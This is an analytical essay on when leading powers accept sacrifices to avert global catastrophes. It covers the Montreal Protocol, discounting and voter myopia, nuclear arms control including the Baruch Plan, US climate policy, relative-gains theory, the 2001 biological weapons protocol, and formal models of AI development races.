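If the United States had acted alone, it would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100, yet the estimated benefits were 65 times the costs. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths among Americans while ozone depletion was delayed. The EPA counted only people born before 2075, valued each life at $3 million and discounted future amounts by 2 per cent a year. A higher discount rate would have reduced the benefits, but only a very large reduction would have brought them below the costs.

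The EPA published these final figures eleven months after the United States signed, so they cannot explain the decision to sign. Officials did have a rougher estimate in May 1987, when the president's Council of Economic Advisers calculated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer and cost no more than $13 billion. The council estimated that the benefits would be about 100 times the costs. Sunstein credits this analysis with settling a dispute inside the Reagan administration. Responding to Sunstein's article in 2008, the lawyer Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thought the comparison with climate change downplayed important differences between the two problems.

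Sunstein argues that the ozone problem was not a Prisoner's Dilemma for the United States, because it gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did. The White House papers are more cautious, stating that American action alone would not protect the ozone layer effectively. They also show that officials wanted a treaty partly so that American companies would not face further domestic rules while foreign competitors escaped them. A court order required the EPA to propose a decision on such rules by December 1987.

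Industry at first resisted controls on CFCs. A senior executive at DuPont, the world's largest producer, told senators that the link between CFCs and ozone loss was purely speculative. But American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. When the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the same ban. Because the ban was already in force at home, this proposal would have cost the United States almost nothing more.

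In 1986, after progress on substitutes and the discovery of an ozone "hole" over Antarctica, DuPont supported an international freeze. Sunstein thinks that it was protecting its reputation, that CFCs were not especially profitable, and that American producers expected to do well in the market for replacements. Some Europeans suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes. Britain, whose own large producer was Imperial Chemical Industries, opposed strict controls. The Americans proposed cuts of up to 95 per cent, the European Community wanted a freeze, and they compromised on the 50 per cent cut.

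The treaty also needed to stop production from moving to countries that stayed out, a risk DuPont had warned about. Those countries would benefit from a healthy ozone layer even if they never joined, but members could close their markets to them. The protocol barred members from importing the controlled chemicals from nonmembers. As more countries joined, nonmembers had fewer places to sell, so the pressure to join grew. American negotiators wanted these restrictions both to attract members and to protect American industry.

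Trade pressure might not have been enough to bring in developing countries. They used few CFCs but expected to need more, and those with mostly dark-skinned populations faced less risk of skin cancer. The protocol let developing countries increase their use up to a limit for ten years before they had to halve it. Richer countries later set up a fund to help them, which Sunstein puts at $400 million initially. So a dominant power had to pay for weaker participants here too, even though the danger depended on the sum of all countries' efforts.

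Governments strengthened the protocol in 1990 and agreed to phase out CFCs. Sunstein reports that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals eventually fell by more than 95 per cent. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The regime worked even though the United States had to give something up, mainly because the sacrifice was small. DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, but CFCs made up only a small part of the price of most products that used them. Ben Lieberman disputed that the change was cheap. In *The High Cost of Cool*, a critique from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, he put the cost of the faster phase-out at $445 to $994 per American household, or between $40 billion and $100 billion for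 the nearly 100 million households at the time. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the EPA's estimated benefits, though Lieberman thought official studies exaggerated those benefits.

The American armed forces had an interest in halons, which are used to extinguish fires. Fire extinguishing made up less than 3 per cent of the American tonnage of ozone-depleting chemicals, but about 20 per cent of their potential to destroy ozone. The White House papers nevertheless record support for freezing halons rather than reducing them, because of their defence uses. The 1987 protocol froze them. In 1992 governments agreed to end halon production in developed countries by 1994, but armed forces could keep using recycled stocks.

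A leading power is therefore more likely to restrain itself when it can replace what it gives up. Policy can encourage substitutes. The 1978 ban gave American firms a reason to look for them, which made a wider agreement easier to accept a decade later. Climate agreements also depend on the sum of countries' efforts, but fossil fuels have been much harder to replace.

A substitute helps less when the danger comes from the advantage it preserves. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold without harming the ozone layer. Underground testing avoided spreading fallout, but it left the danger of nuclear war in place because the two superpowers could go on improving their weapons.

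## How far ahead dominant powers look

A leading power that gives something up to prevent a catastrophe makes the sacrifice now, but the disaster might not have happened for decades. Political leaders may neglect such dangers for more than one reason. People who worry about these dangers often blame short terms of office, which they say keep leaders from looking past the next election, but short terms affect some dangers more than others.

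### Four causes of neglect

If a government discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, it values a benefit *t* years away at 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ of what the same benefit would be worth today. A benefit fifty years away keeps 37 per cent of its value at a rate of 2 per cent, but less than 1 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent.

Leaders also leave office, and a president who expects to serve eight years and cares only about results in that time will ignore anything that happens later, whatever the discount rate. Many of the people a distant catastrophe would harm cannot vote because they are children or not yet born. Voters who have never seen a certain kind of disaster may underestimate its likelihood and so not ask for protection.

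A formula shows where each cause enters. Suppose that a sacrifice today would remove a danger completely. Let *D* be the damage from the catastrophe, *q* its yearly chance as voters and leaders see it, and *s* the share of the damage that falls on people the leader answers to. If the danger begins in year *a* and the leader counts the years up to *T*, the sacrifice is worth

*V* = the sum, from *t* = *a* to *t* = *T*, of *s* × *q* × *D* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

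The leader gains by acting if *V* is greater than the cost. Suppose restraint costs 10 now, and the catastrophe would do damage of 1,000 and has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year. The expected loss is then 2 a year. If the leader counts everyone's losses, restraint is worth the following amounts.

| What the leader counts | Danger begins in year 21 | Danger begins next year |
|---|---|---|
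| All future years, discounted at 2% | 67 | 100 |
| All future years, discounted at 10% | 3 | 20 |
| Eight years, discounted at 10% | 0 | 10.7 |
| Four years, discounted at 10% | 0 | 6.3 |

A leader who counts all future years will act against the later danger only if the discount rate is below about 6 per cent. A leader who counts only the next eight years gains nothing by acting against it. But if the danger begins next year, that same leader gets back 10.7 for the 10 given up, and so acts. Short terms of office therefore explain the neglect of slowly building dangers much better than the neglect of dangers that could strike at any time.

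Even a patient leader may refuse restraint for other reasons. If voters think the later danger is a tenth as likely as it is, and the leader accepts their view, restraint is worth 6.7 instead of 67 at a 2 per cent discount rate. The result is the same if only a tenth of the damage would fall on people who can vote now. Milder causes can also add up to a refusal. A leader who discounts at 2 per cent and counts only their own country's quarter of the damage would still choose restraint, valuing it at 17. At 4 per cent, the same leader would value it at less than 6.

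In *Long Problems* (2024), which is mainly about climate change, Thomas Hale argues that early action does the most good but has weak support, because few people have felt any harm yet. He adds that by the time many people have, the institutions that governments set up earlier may no longer fit the problem.

### Disasters that voters have not seen

Fishers who share a lake can each gain by catching more, until few fish are left. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons. Societies can learn to avoid it because they see catches fall and can agree on limits. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) describes a different problem, in which people misjudge and mismanage global catastrophes that are too rare to learn from.

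The public often worries more than experts do after a familiar kind of accident, but Wiener finds that experts often worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. He argues that being unable to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than being uncertain about the danger. He also wants careful analysis first, because a precaution against one catastrophe may raise the chance of another.

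Psychologists have found some reasons for the public's lack of concern. Rendall (2022) writes in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that an average American is roughly as likely to die in an asteroid strike as in a plane crash, but crashes seem the greater threat because they come to mind more easily. People also respond weakly to scale. In one experiment Rendall cites, when a war killed eight times as many people as another, subjects judged it to be only twice as large.

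Voters can overlook prevention even when disasters are fairly common. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, although each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

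Discounting cannot easily explain a gap that large. Even if all of the $15 arrived after twenty years, it would be worth about $2.20 today at a 10 per cent rate. Politicians have a simpler reason to wait, since people notice a relief cheque more readily than a flood that did little damage. Publicity would help if voters never hear about preparedness spending but not if they dislike paying for it, and election returns do not show which is the case.

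### What protection is worth to people alive today

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that present citizens have a great deal to gain from preventing global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. If they are right, the main problem is not that future people have no vote. Shulman and Thornley combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war, into a total of about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent a decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

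They recommend a set of measures that includes prototype vaccines, waste water monitoring for new pathogens, and AI safety research. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the chance of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 of a percentage point. On average, that would save at least 181,500 American lives.

American regulators value such savings in lives by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, $7 million a life, the saving is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that benefit goes to Americans already alive.

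On these figures, even a short term of office should not matter much. The benefit is worth $646 billion if all of it arrives at the end of the decade. If it came evenly over the ten years, the first eight years would be worth about $760 billion and the first four about $430 billion, so the benefit would still exceed the cost within a single presidential term. A government that neglects these measures probably has a reason other than a high discount rate. Its leaders may think that prevention wins no votes, as with disaster preparedness, or they may not believe the estimates.

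The estimates are open to doubt. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk by imagining a large set of worlds that fit the present evidence and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They think 0.5 points is a better guess. But if the true figure were 0.05 points, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the programme would fail their strictest test.

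Their argument also works better for spending than for restraint. They suggest, for example, that the United States take its land-based nuclear missiles off high alert, and they doubt that all their proposed nuclear measures together would cost more than $10 billion over the decade. That sum excludes any military advantage that American commanders believe they would lose. They also accept that very cautious regulation of new technology would burden people alive today, who might miss out on better products and cures for diseases.

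The self-interest of present citizens does not reach very far ahead either. The 80 per cent figure is for a catastrophe in 2035. If one came in 2100, most of the lost years of life would belong to people not yet born.

### A danger that people expect and still accept

Nuclear war could begin this year, so even a fairly short-sighted leader has a reason to prevent it. The public does not seem to think such a war unlikely. Rendall reports two online surveys from 2018 in which Americans put the chance that a nuclear attack would affect them in their lifetimes at close to 50 per cent. Spread over fifty years, that is about 1.4 per cent a year. In one set of expert forecasts that Shulman and Thornley cite, the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia is 0.38 per cent a year. In Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, 75 to 80 per cent of respondents said that a nuclear war with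 NATO would lead to human extinction.

Few people make the danger of nuclear war a political priority. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Americans named inflation as the country's most serious problem. In a 1980s survey at the University of New Hampshire, 44 per cent of students thought there was at least an even chance of nuclear war before 2000, but only 12 per cent were active on issues directly related to it.

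Howard Schuman and colleagues asked Americans in the 1980s why they did not choose nuclear war as the country's most important problem. The most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, whereas unemployment, inflation and budget cuts mattered now. Others said they could do nothing about it. These people thought nuclear war was likely and still put it aside, which differs from the usual account that people neglect rare disasters because they seem improbable.

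Rendall calls nuclear deterrence a "front-loaded good". Nuclear-armed states gain status now and, many people believe, a lower risk of conventional war. The harm comes when deterrence fails, which will probably be after most of today's citizens have died if the yearly risk is low. Each generation before the one that suffers the war may therefore gain by keeping the weapons.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, examines how states came to depend on a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons. It builds on Nathan Sears's work on macrosecuritisation, the process of getting states to treat something as a threat to all of humanity. When the United States built the first atomic bombs, people disagreed about whether they were such a threat. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control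 of atomic energy, or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had organised so much around the weapons that they could not give them up without difficulty and sacrifice.

The Collingridge dilemma, as scholars of technology call it, is that a society can control a technology most easily before it knows enough to want to control it. The political scientist Florian Rabitz describes a similar pattern in international rules on technology. Uncertainty and unequal capabilities make cooperation hard when a technology is new. Cooperation should become easier later, but by then lock-in limits what it can change.

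The 2026 article predicts the same problem with climate engineering, and perhaps with AI. Governments might spray sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, and then feel free to keep burning fossil fuels. If a war or a pandemic later stopped the spraying, temperatures could rise very fast. The chance of that happening in any single year might seem small enough to accept.

Short horizons only partly explain why states keep nuclear weapons. A government that cared equally about every generation would still hesitate to disarm while its rival stayed armed. Rendall thinks disarmament would be feasible under an international government with the power to enforce it, but that states put their sovereignty first. He names Mikhail Gorbachev as the main exception among leaders. Gorbachev made offers to the West partly because of Soviet economic problems and partly because he deeply feared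 nuclear war, but in Rendall's view Western governments did not respond in kind.

### Why patience can delay an agreement

A leader who cared more about the future would find agreements easier to keep, but might take longer to reach them. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled two states that first bargain over the terms of a deal and then decide whether to stick to it. A state that cheats gains until the other detects it, and then cooperation ends for good. Each state keeps the deal if

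*r* × *L* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) ÷ (*a* − *z*)],

where *L* is the time it takes to detect cheating, *a* is the yearly gain from cheating, *z* is the yearly gain from keeping the deal, and *c* is the yearly cost once cooperation has ended. Suppose that *a* is 2, *z* is 0.4 and *c* is 0.1. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the deal holds if inspectors can detect cheating within about 2.7 years. At 2 per cent, they have about 13.6 years.

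Before any of this, each state holds out for the version of the deal that it prefers. Suppose that cooperation is worth 1 a year in total, and that the states could split it 60–40 or 40–60. If they do not settle at once, the expected delay is

*g* ÷ (*r* × [1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *g*]),

where *g* is the difference between the two versions for each state, here 0.2, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are what the two states lose each year without a deal. If each loses 0.1, the expected delay is two years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and ten years at 2 per cent. Better terms are worth more to a patient state because it cares about all the years in which it will enjoy them, and a year of waiting costs it relatively little.

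Delay is dangerous when the deal would prevent a catastrophe. If the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens is about 2 per cent during a two-year delay and almost 10 per cent during a ten-year delay. States that take this risk seriously will settle sooner, because it makes going without a deal worse. If each state lost 0.6 a year without a deal instead of 0.1, the expected delay at a 2 per cent discount rate would fall from ten years to five.

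Fearon uses the model to explain the early Cold War arms race. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate. Doubts about whether cheating could be detected did hold back the talks of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was sure that inspectors would spy. But the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also saw a reason to wait. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and he did not want to give up that bargaining power for little in return. Satellites later made it possible to check on missiles. Even then, the talks that led to the 1972 arms agreements dragged on over which weapons to count and how many each side could keep.

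A dominant power may be especially tempted to wait. In the bargaining model, the more powerful state is the one that loses less without a deal, and it is less willing to abide by terms that favour the other. A domestic deadline can end the standoff, as it did in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s. Negotiators made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the US president's negotiating authority from Congress ran out.

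These cases illustrate Fearon's argument more than they test it, because he had no good way to measure leaders' discount rates. States that expect a deal to fail also have no reason to bargain seriously, so the history of serious negotiations leaves out many cases in which enforcement was the obstacle.

David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) gives another reason a long view may hinder cooperation. Established powers that focus on the near term often cooperate with a rising state, because the benefits come now and the state's future intentions are uncertain. If they looked further ahead, they might try to limit its rise.

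### The United States and climate agreements

Climate change resembles the danger that begins in year 21, because most of the benefit of cutting emissions comes late. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The Kyoto Protocol, which governments agreed that December, required the United States to cut emissions to 7 per cent below their 1990 level but set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

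Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target. President Obama brought the United States into the agreement without a Senate vote, President Trump took it out in 2020, and President Biden rejoined in 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered the country out of the 1992 climate convention on which the Paris Agreement rests, along with dozens of other international bodies.

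Short terms of office cannot explain these reversals, because all of these presidents faced the same two-term limit. They also cannot explain why the United States led on the ozone layer but not on climate, because the benefits of the Montreal Protocol stretched over generations too, and the United States signed it only ten years before Kyoto.

In comparing the two agreements, Sunstein pointed to their costs and benefits. Using estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, he put Kyoto's cost to the United States at $325 billion and its benefit to the country at $12 billion. The benefit would have had to be about 27 times as large to match the cost. Cutting the discount rate from 5 to 2 per cent makes a benefit a hundred years away worth about 18 times as much, so even that change might not have raised Kyoto's benefit to the United States above its cost. The protocol would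 have slowed warming only slightly, partly because it left out countries whose emissions were growing fast.

Indifference to other countries can matter as much as indifference to the future. American agencies estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office compared two of these estimates. The Obama administration's figure was about $50 and the first Trump administration's about $7, both at a 3 per cent discount rate. The main difference was that Trump's officials left out damage abroad. When they raised the discount rate to 7 per cent, their figure fell to about $1.

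Domestic industry had a more direct influence. Robert Byrd, one of the two main sponsors of the 1997 resolution, was a senator from the coal state of West Virginia. When Bush rejected Kyoto, he also dropped a campaign promise to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, arguing that limits would push utilities from coal to gas and raise electricity prices. In 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions. Forty-four Democrats, many from coal or manufacturing districts, broke with their party's leaders and voted against it. The Senate never voted on the bill.

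But companies disagreed. ExxonMobil and other large oil companies urged Trump in 2017 to stay in the Paris Agreement, which placed no binding limit on American emissions. Emissions fell anyway, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheaper gas. In 2022 Congress passed large clean energy subsidies that paid firms and households immediately. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut many of them short, although much of the investment had gone to Republican districts. Party loyalty can evidently outweigh local business interests as well as distant benefits.

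The record fits a combination of causes better than any single one. Few voters reward politicians for climate policy because most of the benefit is far off, so opposition from a few exposed industries, or fear of losing ground to China, can be enough to defeat it. Rendall quotes an expert on environmental politics who says that people care about global heating but rarely rank it near the top of their concerns.

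Short horizons and industry influence are also hard to separate because governments choose their own discount rates. In 2023 Biden's EPA used a rate of 2 per cent, counted damage worldwide and put the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne. Officials know roughly what result a given rate will produce, so a high rate may reflect industry pressure as well as real impatience.

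## When safety would cost the leader its advantage

A government that cared as much about the next century as about next year could still reject an agreement that made its country safer if the agreement helped a rival more. Caring about the long run does not remove this objection, and may strengthen it if Edelstein is right about how far-sighted powers treat a rising state.

### Gains that a rival could use

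Realists argue that states compare their gains with those of their rivals, because only their own strength protects them if a rival turns hostile. The political scientist Joseph Grieco put this concern for relative gains into a formula in 1988. Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on his article, gives it as

*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, *k* is how much the state minds a gap between them, and *U* is what the agreement is worth to it overall. If a leader would gain 2 from an agreement and its rival would gain 5, the agreement is worth 2 − 3*k* to the leader. It refuses once *k* exceeds two thirds.

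A safety agreement can create this gap even if it protects both sides equally. Suppose the lower risk is worth 6 to each state, but the leader must give up a technological lead worth 4 while the rival abandons projects worth 1. The leader then gains 2 and the rival gains 5. A payment of 1.5 from the rival would close the gap by leaving each side with 3.5, if the leader were willing to accept money in exchange for its military lead.

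The gap matters less when the danger is greater. If the lower risk were worth 60 to each side instead of 6, the leader would gain 56 and the rival 59, and the leader would refuse only if *k* were above about 19. A leader that still refuses probably doubts that the danger is so large or that the agreement would reduce it. If it doubts neither, it must fear the rival's extra gain almost as much as the catastrophe.

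Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that a state's concern for relative gains, which Grieco's *k* seems to treat as a fixed attitude, depends on the state's situation, and above all on whether it could gain from war. According to an essay on E-International Relations, cooperation is feasible if the losses from fighting are large enough to deter it. For example, an agreement might give the leader a gain of 2 and its rival a larger gain that would let it take 4 from the leader by force. The rival would attack if its losses in the war were only 1, leaving the leader 2 worse off for having signed. If those losses were 10, the rival would not attack, and the leader could safely keep its gain.

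On this reasoning, nuclear-armed rivals should find it easier to cooperate than earlier great powers did, unless the technology under discussion might let one of them disarm the other. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could do this reliably. Karl Mueller, another contributor, replies in effect that leaders may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the fear is mistaken.

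In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but found that they matter much less when more states are involved. Suppose that the leader compares its gain with the average gain of nine other states. If a deal gives the leader 2, one partner 5 and the other eight states nothing, that average is about 0.6. The leader gains more than the average, so it signs whatever its *k*.

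This reply is weaker for protection that nobody can be excluded from. If all nine of the other states gained 5, the average would also be 5, and the leader would again refuse once *k* passed two thirds. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, similarly claims that Snidal's conclusions are wrong for public goods with many actors. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), a published exchange with Snidal and Powell, Grieco wrote that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument and that Powell had left out other reasons for states to care about a gap.

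### Threats to humanity and threats to the nation

How much a government cares about the gap may also depend on whom it thinks it is protecting. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy that would protect all of humankind, rely partly on mutual restraint and plan across generations. He then tried to explain why great powers do not behave this way. *Two meetings*, a tribute published by Global Policy after his death, calls his explanation a theory of macrosecuritisation failure.

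Sears's explanation was rivalry among the great powers. They are the states best able to remove a threat to humanity, but because they compete with each other, each treats it as a threat to the nation. Each then tries to stop its enemies from being the first to get a weapon that could end civilisation. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, describes the difference between protecting humanity and protecting the nation as security "with" possible adversaries versus security "against" them. He thinks governments will protect humanity only if they come to see doing so as part of their own national security.

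In a rival explanation, the problem is the system of sovereign states. According to *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), states assume that they will exist indefinitely, which conflicts with warnings that humanity could go extinct. Policymakers resolve the conflict by coming to see the danger as something humanity can live with forever. If this is right, even friendly states would struggle to act on such warnings, whereas better relations between the great powers should help a great deal if Sears is right.

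A state can also serve its own power by speaking for humanity. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy like the one Sears wanted would safeguard humanity or "globalise" power. Soviet diplomats had a similar suspicion about the first American plan to control the atomic bomb.

### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, told the other members that they faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control nuclear production and research everywhere, hold all the technical information and send inspectors into every country.

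The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as international control took effect. Baruch also wanted to stop the Security Council's five permanent members from using their vetoes to escape punishment for violations. As Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes, the official American report on which he based his plan had deliberately avoided the subject of the veto.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a draft convention. It would have required states to destroy all atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

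The Soviet Union had three main objections to Baruch's terms:

- *The veto.* In a speech that Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces, Gromyko said that the American proposal would undermine the unanimity of the great powers on which the Security Council rested. Moscow expected to be outvoted in almost any international body of the time.
- *Inspection.* According to Time, the Soviets held that they could not reconcile it with national security. Secrecy was one of their few protections against a country that had the bomb when they did not.
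- *The order of events.* They wanted the United States to disarm before the authority began work, because it could otherwise use its monopoly to pressure everyone else during the negotiations.

The order of events was a problem for both sides. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. If the process had then broken down, the United States would have had a monopoly on the bomb and a good map of Soviet industry. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own. Even after full disarmament, the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb and had more experience than the Soviets.

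In December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without Soviet agreement, the plan was never adopted.

Accounts of the failure disagree about which side was unwilling to agree. Nuremberg.media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), which is sympathetic to Moscow, blames the United States. It claims that Washington was counting on a long nuclear monopoly and that the Soviets would have joined if the weapons had first been banned and the Security Council had kept its authority. Baruch's added demand to limit the veto gives this account some support, since he had little reason to think Stalin would accept it.

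Soviet records suggest otherwise. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense for him to criticise the plan and offer a reasonable-sounding alternative. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb and knew Truman would not give up his. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* adds that Stalin and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

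Stalin's programme makes it unlikely that gentler American terms would have been enough. But this case doesn't show whether the United States would have disarmed, because the Soviet refusal meant that it never had to. An earlier approach might have had a better chance. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins its list of control proposals with those of the physicist Niels Bohr in July 1944, a year before the first atomic test.

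The case fits Sears's theory because both governments talked about saving humanity and then argued over which of them would be vulnerable to the other. But it does not favor his theory over Grieco's, since Grieco would expect the same outcome from any two states that cared about relative gains, whatever language their diplomats used. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly after four years, and both countries then lived with the danger Baruch had described.

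### The biological weapons protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons, but it has no system for checking whether members obey. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add one. In 2001 the chairman of the talks proposed a draft that combined declarations of relevant sites, visits to those sites, and investigations of suspected breaches.

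Over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states spoke in support of the draft on 23 and 24 July, directly or through a group, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it, and the talks collapsed. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called the US decision a double rejection because the United States also refused to keep negotiating an agreement of this kind.

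In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley (2001) argued that the protocol would not help the United States verify whether others were complying, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. According to *Proposed Biological Weapons Protocol Unfixable, U.S. Official Says* (Kellerhals, 2001), Mahley wanted to protect American preparations against biological attack, sensitive commercial information and existing export controls.

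There were serious reasons to doubt that the protocol would have worked. Laboratories use much the same equipment to make vaccines as to make weapons, and a secret programme can be small. Supporters hoped to make governments unsure whether they could hide a weapons programme, though they did not expect to catch every cheat. If each visit to a guilty site had a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, ten visits would have about a 40 per cent chance. But a government that did its weapons work at an undeclared site would face no routine visits there.

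Some specialists also thought that the talks would have failed even without the American announcement, because a few states wanted to weaken the convention and were refusing to agree until others met their demands. Support for the draft may also have been weaker than it looked. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that some diplomats suspected delegations of endorsing the text to score "cheap points", knowing that the Americans were about to reject it.

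Other Americans judged the draft differently. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001) records a congressional hearing held two weeks before the rejection, at which former ambassador James Leonard accepted that the protocol had clear imperfections but argued that completing it would make the United States more secure.

Mahley's two complaints were hard to satisfy together. More intrusive visits would have answered the complaint about weak detection but put more secrets at risk. The United States had a large biodefence programme and a leading biotechnology industry, so it had more secrets to protect than most members. It had already given up biological weapons, but it refused to give up secrecy and would have had a reason to keep it however far ahead it planned.

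AI may present the same difficulty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are so closely connected that verifying limits would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies instead agree on standards that make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones.

### Is a leader with a large lead safer?

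A state that is far ahead can slow down without losing first place. Several formal models of technology races differ on whether it would.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between them.

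When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). It stays out of the contest as long as the second amount is at least as large as the first, so the most caution that the leader can afford is

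*s* = Δ ÷ *e*,

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the leader takes every precaution and the danger disappears.

The model also suggests that information can be harmful. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster if capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

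| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team cuts its precautions when it learns that it has a close rival, and has less reason to do so when it knows no team's capabilities. The danger is greater with five teams than with two in every case shown. More enmity also raises the danger, except when there are only two teams and neither knows any capabilities. In that case, both teams take every precaution at either level of enmity.

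*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states instead of a group of teams and allows them to wait. Each state's knowledge of a technology grows over time through three levels, and at the third the technology is safe. In each period a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker but safer version, or hold off. A disaster is a loss of 1 for each state. Losing the race is a smaller loss, *e*, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

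In this model, the effect of a lead depends on the state that is behind. If that state is too far behind to have much chance, or does not much mind losing, it waits, and the race is safer than a close one. If it hates to lose and its cruder technology might still win, it gambles on that technology. The leader may then rush as well, to end the race before the other side causes a disaster. If the weaker state catches up, both may become more careful, because each can now compete with a version of the technology it understands better. A moderate lead over a capable rival that hates to lose can therefore be more dangerous than no lead.

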